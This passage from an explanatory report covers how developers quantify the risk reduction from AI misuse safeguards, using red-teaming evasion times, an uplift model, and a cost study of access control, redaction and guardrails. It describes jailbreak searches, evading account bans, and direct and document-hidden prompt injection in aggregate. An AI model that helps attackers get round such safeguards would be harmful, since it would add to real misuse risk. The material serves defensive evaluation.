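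Clymer and colleagues want any errors to overstate the risk. The red-teamers should therefore be more skilled than real novices and have at least the same resources. They can work through the requests in any order, although a real attacker would need the answers in a useful sequence. The developer should pay them for success and make sure they own no shares in the company, since shareholders could lose money if the tests delayed a launch.

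The argument fails if the tested safeguards are stronger than the deployed ones, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system that users reach.

### A separate test for account bans

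Account bans are hard to include in ordinary red-teaming. Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results more variable. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose two tests.

In the main test, instead of banning red-teamers, the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to be careful. The penalty comes from the ban test, in which a separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust this penalty for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The developer needs to repeat the ban test only if the identity checks change.

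Suppose a red-teamer takes one week to find a jailbreak, would have had four accounts banned along the way, and would need half a week to replace each one. The total time is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 weeks, two of which come from bans. If replacing an account took only ten minutes, bans would add less than an hour.

This design lets the developer isolate the effect of bans by recalculating the risk without the ban penalty. But it only measures what bans add to the other safeguards, and they might add nothing alone. In the example, classifiers log the suspicious requests that lead to a ban, so there might be few bans without them. Unlike overlapping filters, bans and classifiers can reduce risk by more together than the sum of their separate effects. The time penalty also leaves out people who give up after their first ban, so it may understate the benefit of bans.

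The test also needs to be adjusted for patching. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours to stop newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could fulfill every request before the next update, while a real novice would benefit from only a few answers a day. The test therefore triggers an update after 24 hours or three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can give several variants of each one to different red-teamers and see how patching affects each variant. This gives a less noisy estimate of what happens after a discovery, but the variants don't count as independent discoveries.

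### From lost time to lower risk

Clymer and colleagues then put the evasion times into an "uplift model". It assumes that attackers will spend only a limited time on an attempt, so the time they lose to safeguards lowers their chance of success. The model has these inputs:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from each success.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers spend on an attempt.
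- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success with no assistant, with the unprotected assistant and with the protected one.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

The annual risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

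R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

risk added by the assistant = R_post − R_none

In the paper, the first of these equations has p_pre instead of p_none. This must be a mistake, because it would make the risk with no assistant equal to the risk with an unprotected assistant, and any useful safeguard would then make the added risk negative.

A fourth equation connects the model to the red-teaming results:

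p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r/Q is the time an attacker would need for r requests without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading them. With safeguards, the attacker takes E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success. For example, if 30 requests take three weeks without safeguards and evasion adds another three, an attacker facing safeguards has the same chance of success after six weeks as one using the unprotected assistant has after three.

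In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year. Half last 4 weeks, 30% last 8 weeks and 20% last 20 weeks. An attempt lasting t weeks has a t/100 chance of success with the unprotected assistant and a t/400 chance with no assistant. A control then uses up three weeks of each attacker's time. The table shows the expected number of successes per year.

| Length of attempt | Attempts | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Assistant with the control |
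|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 8 weeks | 6 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 20 weeks | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| All | 20 | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.08 |

The control prevents 0.60 successes a year, which is 36% of the total risk. But 0.42 successes a year would happen even if the assistant didn't exist. The assistant adds 1.26 a year without the control and 0.66 with it, so the control removes 48% of the risk that the assistant adds. Both percentages are correct, so the developer has to state which one it is reporting.

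The benefit depends heavily on how long attackers persist. The control prevents 75% of successes among the 4-week attempts but only 15% among the 20-week attempts. If every attacker were willing to spend 20 weeks, the control would remove only 15% of the total risk, even though its red-teaming result would be the same.

It also depends on the estimate of three weeks:

| Weeks lost to the control | Successes per year | Reduction in total risk | Reduction in added risk |
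|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.48 | 12% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 36% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.78 | 54% | 71% |
| 12 | 0.54 | 68% | 90% |
| 15 or more | 0.42 | 75% | 100% |

This table assumes that attackers stop using the assistant once it takes them more time than it saves. The published equations don't include that choice. At 12 weeks, they would give 0.32 successes a year, fewer than with no assistant, even though attackers could still work without one.

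The same table gives the value of a single control within a stack. If bans account for two of the three weeks, removing them raises successes from 1.08 to 1.48 a year, so their marginal risk reduction is 0.40 successes a year. A new control that raises the total from three weeks to six prevents another 0.30, half as many as the first three weeks did. The new control prevents fewer than that if the same jailbreak gets past both it and the old safeguards, because the evasion times then can't be added together.

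An average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half of the attackers find a working jailbreak online and lose no time, while the rest lose six weeks. The average is still three weeks, but the expected number of successes is 1.23 instead of 1.08. Clymer and colleagues keep a separate curve for each red-teamer and use the whole distribution, which avoids this error as long as the red-teamers vary as much as real attackers do.

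A control's effect also depends on whether it takes up attackers' time once or repeatedly. The three weeks in the example are spent only once, like the time spent searching for a universal jailbreak. If attackers instead had to spend a week on evasion for every week of useful work, the control would halve the chance of success for both short and long attempts, leaving 0.84 successes a year. Controls that repeatedly take up attackers' time are therefore especially valuable against persistent attackers.

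### Assumptions and changes after launch

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the model's inputs so that the errors overstate the risk. For instance, the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time and that the number of attempts is fixed. If an unprotected assistant encouraged more people to try, raising the number of attempts from 20 to 30, there would be 2.52 successes a year. A control that brought attempts back down to 20 and took up three weeks of each attacker's time would then prevent 1.44 successes. A developer that assumed 20 attempts both with and without the control would count only 0.60, less than half of the benefit.

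The estimate can also go out of date if someone publishes a universal jailbreak after launch. The hypothetical developer keeps testing throughout deployment, which includes searching for jailbreaks that people share or sell. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. The risk rose quickly and then leveled off, but it took three months to cross the threshold. The simulation used example inputs, so it doesn't show that a month is safe in general. A month would clearly be too long if an attacker could cause serious harm within days or with only a few answers. The researchers leave such cases as an open problem.

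### Pricing controls by expected loss

For more ordinary security failures, an evaluator can put a price on each success. Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, did this for a chatbot that looks up documents in a store of invented names and social security numbers. They compared three controls:

- access control, which they modeled by making the personal data unavailable to the chatbot;
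- redaction, which removes names and other personal details from documents before the model reads them;
- NeMo Guardrails, a product that checks answers against a set of rules.

They ran five kinds of automated attack against each version and estimated the chance of success as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. This is the posterior mean under a uniform prior. They then simulated the losses 10,000 times, using cost ranges based on a report about data breaches. The average loss in the table is the mean of each range's distribution.

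| Attack | Average loss per success | Attempts | Successes, no control | Access control | Redaction | NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | $185,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Instructions hidden in documents | $74,000 | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct prompt injection | $54,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Prompts from an attack model | $35,000 | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
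| Making the model repeat text | $3,700 | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |
| **Total expected loss** | | | **$313,712** | **$18,966** | **$134,425** | **$312,256** |

Access control cut the expected loss by about 94%. The return on a control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's cost. Moulton and colleagues set that cost at $30,000 for each of the three controls. The return was 9.83 for access control, 5.97 for redaction and 0.05 for NeMo Guardrails.

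Even the 0.05 is probably noise. NeMo Guardrails didn't reduce the number of successes for any kind of attack, and five more attacks succeeded in the test that made the model repeat text. Its expected loss should therefore have been about $100 higher than with no control, but the simulated loss was $1,456 lower. Most of that difference came from leaks of personal data, where all 50 attacks succeeded in both conditions and only the random draws could have changed. Calculating the averages directly would have avoided the problem.

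The result for access control is large enough that noise doesn't matter, but it depends on how the control was modeled. The study made the data unavailable to everyone, which guarantees that it won't leak but also prevents authorized users from getting the answers they need. A real access control has to distinguish these users from attackers, and the study didn't test how often it would get that wrong. It also isn't obvious why removing personal data would stop all 500 direct prompt injections. If access control had prevented only the data leaks, it would have cut the expected loss by about 56%, almost the same as redaction.

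The returns also depend on how often attacks happen. Moulton and colleagues describe the $30,000 as an annual cost, but the expected loss covers one attack of each kind. A return of 9.83 therefore assumes one such set of attacks a year. If a company faces one set every ten years, access control saves about $29,000 a year, slightly less than its $30,000 cost.

The attacks came from Garak, an automated testing tool, mostly with its default settings, and weren't tailored to the controls. The researchers ran each set once per control, against one small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The study is a useful demonstration of the calculation but weak evidence of what these products would save a company with a stronger model and attackers who adapt. The researchers also assumed that every control cost the same, so the returns can't show which is the best value. If access control cost $60,000 and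 redaction cost $15,000, redaction would have the higher return, at about 12 to 5.

### When attackers go elsewhere

A control on one model may lead attackers to use another. Suppose that in the uplift example a second company offers a weaker assistant without safeguards, and attackers who use it have a t/200 chance of success. When the first company adds its three-week control, the attackers with only four weeks switch to the weaker assistant. The number of successes falls from 1.68 to 1.18 a year instead of 1.08. The number can't fall below 0.84, however strong the first company makes its control.

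This also changes what "no assistant" should mean in the uplift model. If the baseline includes the second company's product, the first company's unprotected assistant adds 0.84 successes a year. If it doesn't, the assistant adds 1.26. Leaving out the second product may overstate how much the first company's control prevents, because attackers can switch products. But including it can make a control look useless when it would work if every company adopted it. If two companies offered equally capable, unprotected assistants, each could correctly calculate that a control on its own product would prevent nothing, even though a three-week control on both would prevent 0.60 successes a year, provided that attackers couldn't use one jailbreak search for both. An evaluator should therefore report the effect of a control both with other models as they are and with the same control on all of them.

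Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude more generally that safeguards on one model's outputs can't fully contain the risk from all the models an attacker can use. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) similarly finds that in scholarly publishing, defenses against AI misuse rarely remove a risk without moving it elsewhere. Sophisticated users may adapt, while ordinary users still face the false alarms.

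Attackers can also stay with the same model and imitate its honest users. If a researcher and an attacker send the same question with the same explanation, a control that checks only the text must allow both requests or block both. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* derives the minimum help that attackers will get, in the worst case, from a model that remains useful to honest users. A credential that is hard to copy can complement existing safeguards, as long as it predicts how people will use the answers.

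Measures outside the AI system aren't affected by a change of model. Clymer and colleagues point out that better defenses in society, such as more secure infrastructure, can reduce the chance of a success or the damage it does. In the example with one assistant, a measure that halves the damage from each success reduces the harm as much as cutting successes from 1.68 to 0.84, which is more than the three-week control achieves. Such a measure would also work against attackers who use another company's model or no AI at all.

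### Numbers that experts have to supply

Red-teaming provides only one of the uplift model's inputs, the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' persistence and the chance of success without AI. They also use tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. For the rarest and most severe harms, there may be no past successes to check these estimates against.

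In the example, the control prevents 0.03 successes per attempt (0.60 / 20). If one expert expects 5 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the control prevents $1.5 million of damage a year. If another expects 80 attempts and $250 million, it prevents $600 million. These estimates differ by a factor of 400, even though the control and the red-teaming results are the same. The relative reduction is a much safer figure to report, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, leaving 36% in both cases. But it still depends on the experts' estimates of persistence and the chance of success, and it can't show whether the control is worth its cost.

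Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. That is reasonable if the developer publishes the inputs and shows how the result changes across plausible values, since a single figure would hide most of the uncertainty. Always choosing the most pessimistic value isn't a full solution either. The researchers warn that overly cautious evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

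A low estimate of total risk doesn't show that the safeguards are keeping it low. As the AI Security Institute notes, a developer can sometimes argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Suppose the assistant in the example were much weaker, with a t/350 chance of success. Without safeguards, it would add only 0.06 successes a year, so even a perfect control could prevent no more than that. If the company's next model raised the chance to t/100, the assistant would add 1.26 successes a year without safeguards, and the earlier model's low risk would not be evidence that the control could prevent them.
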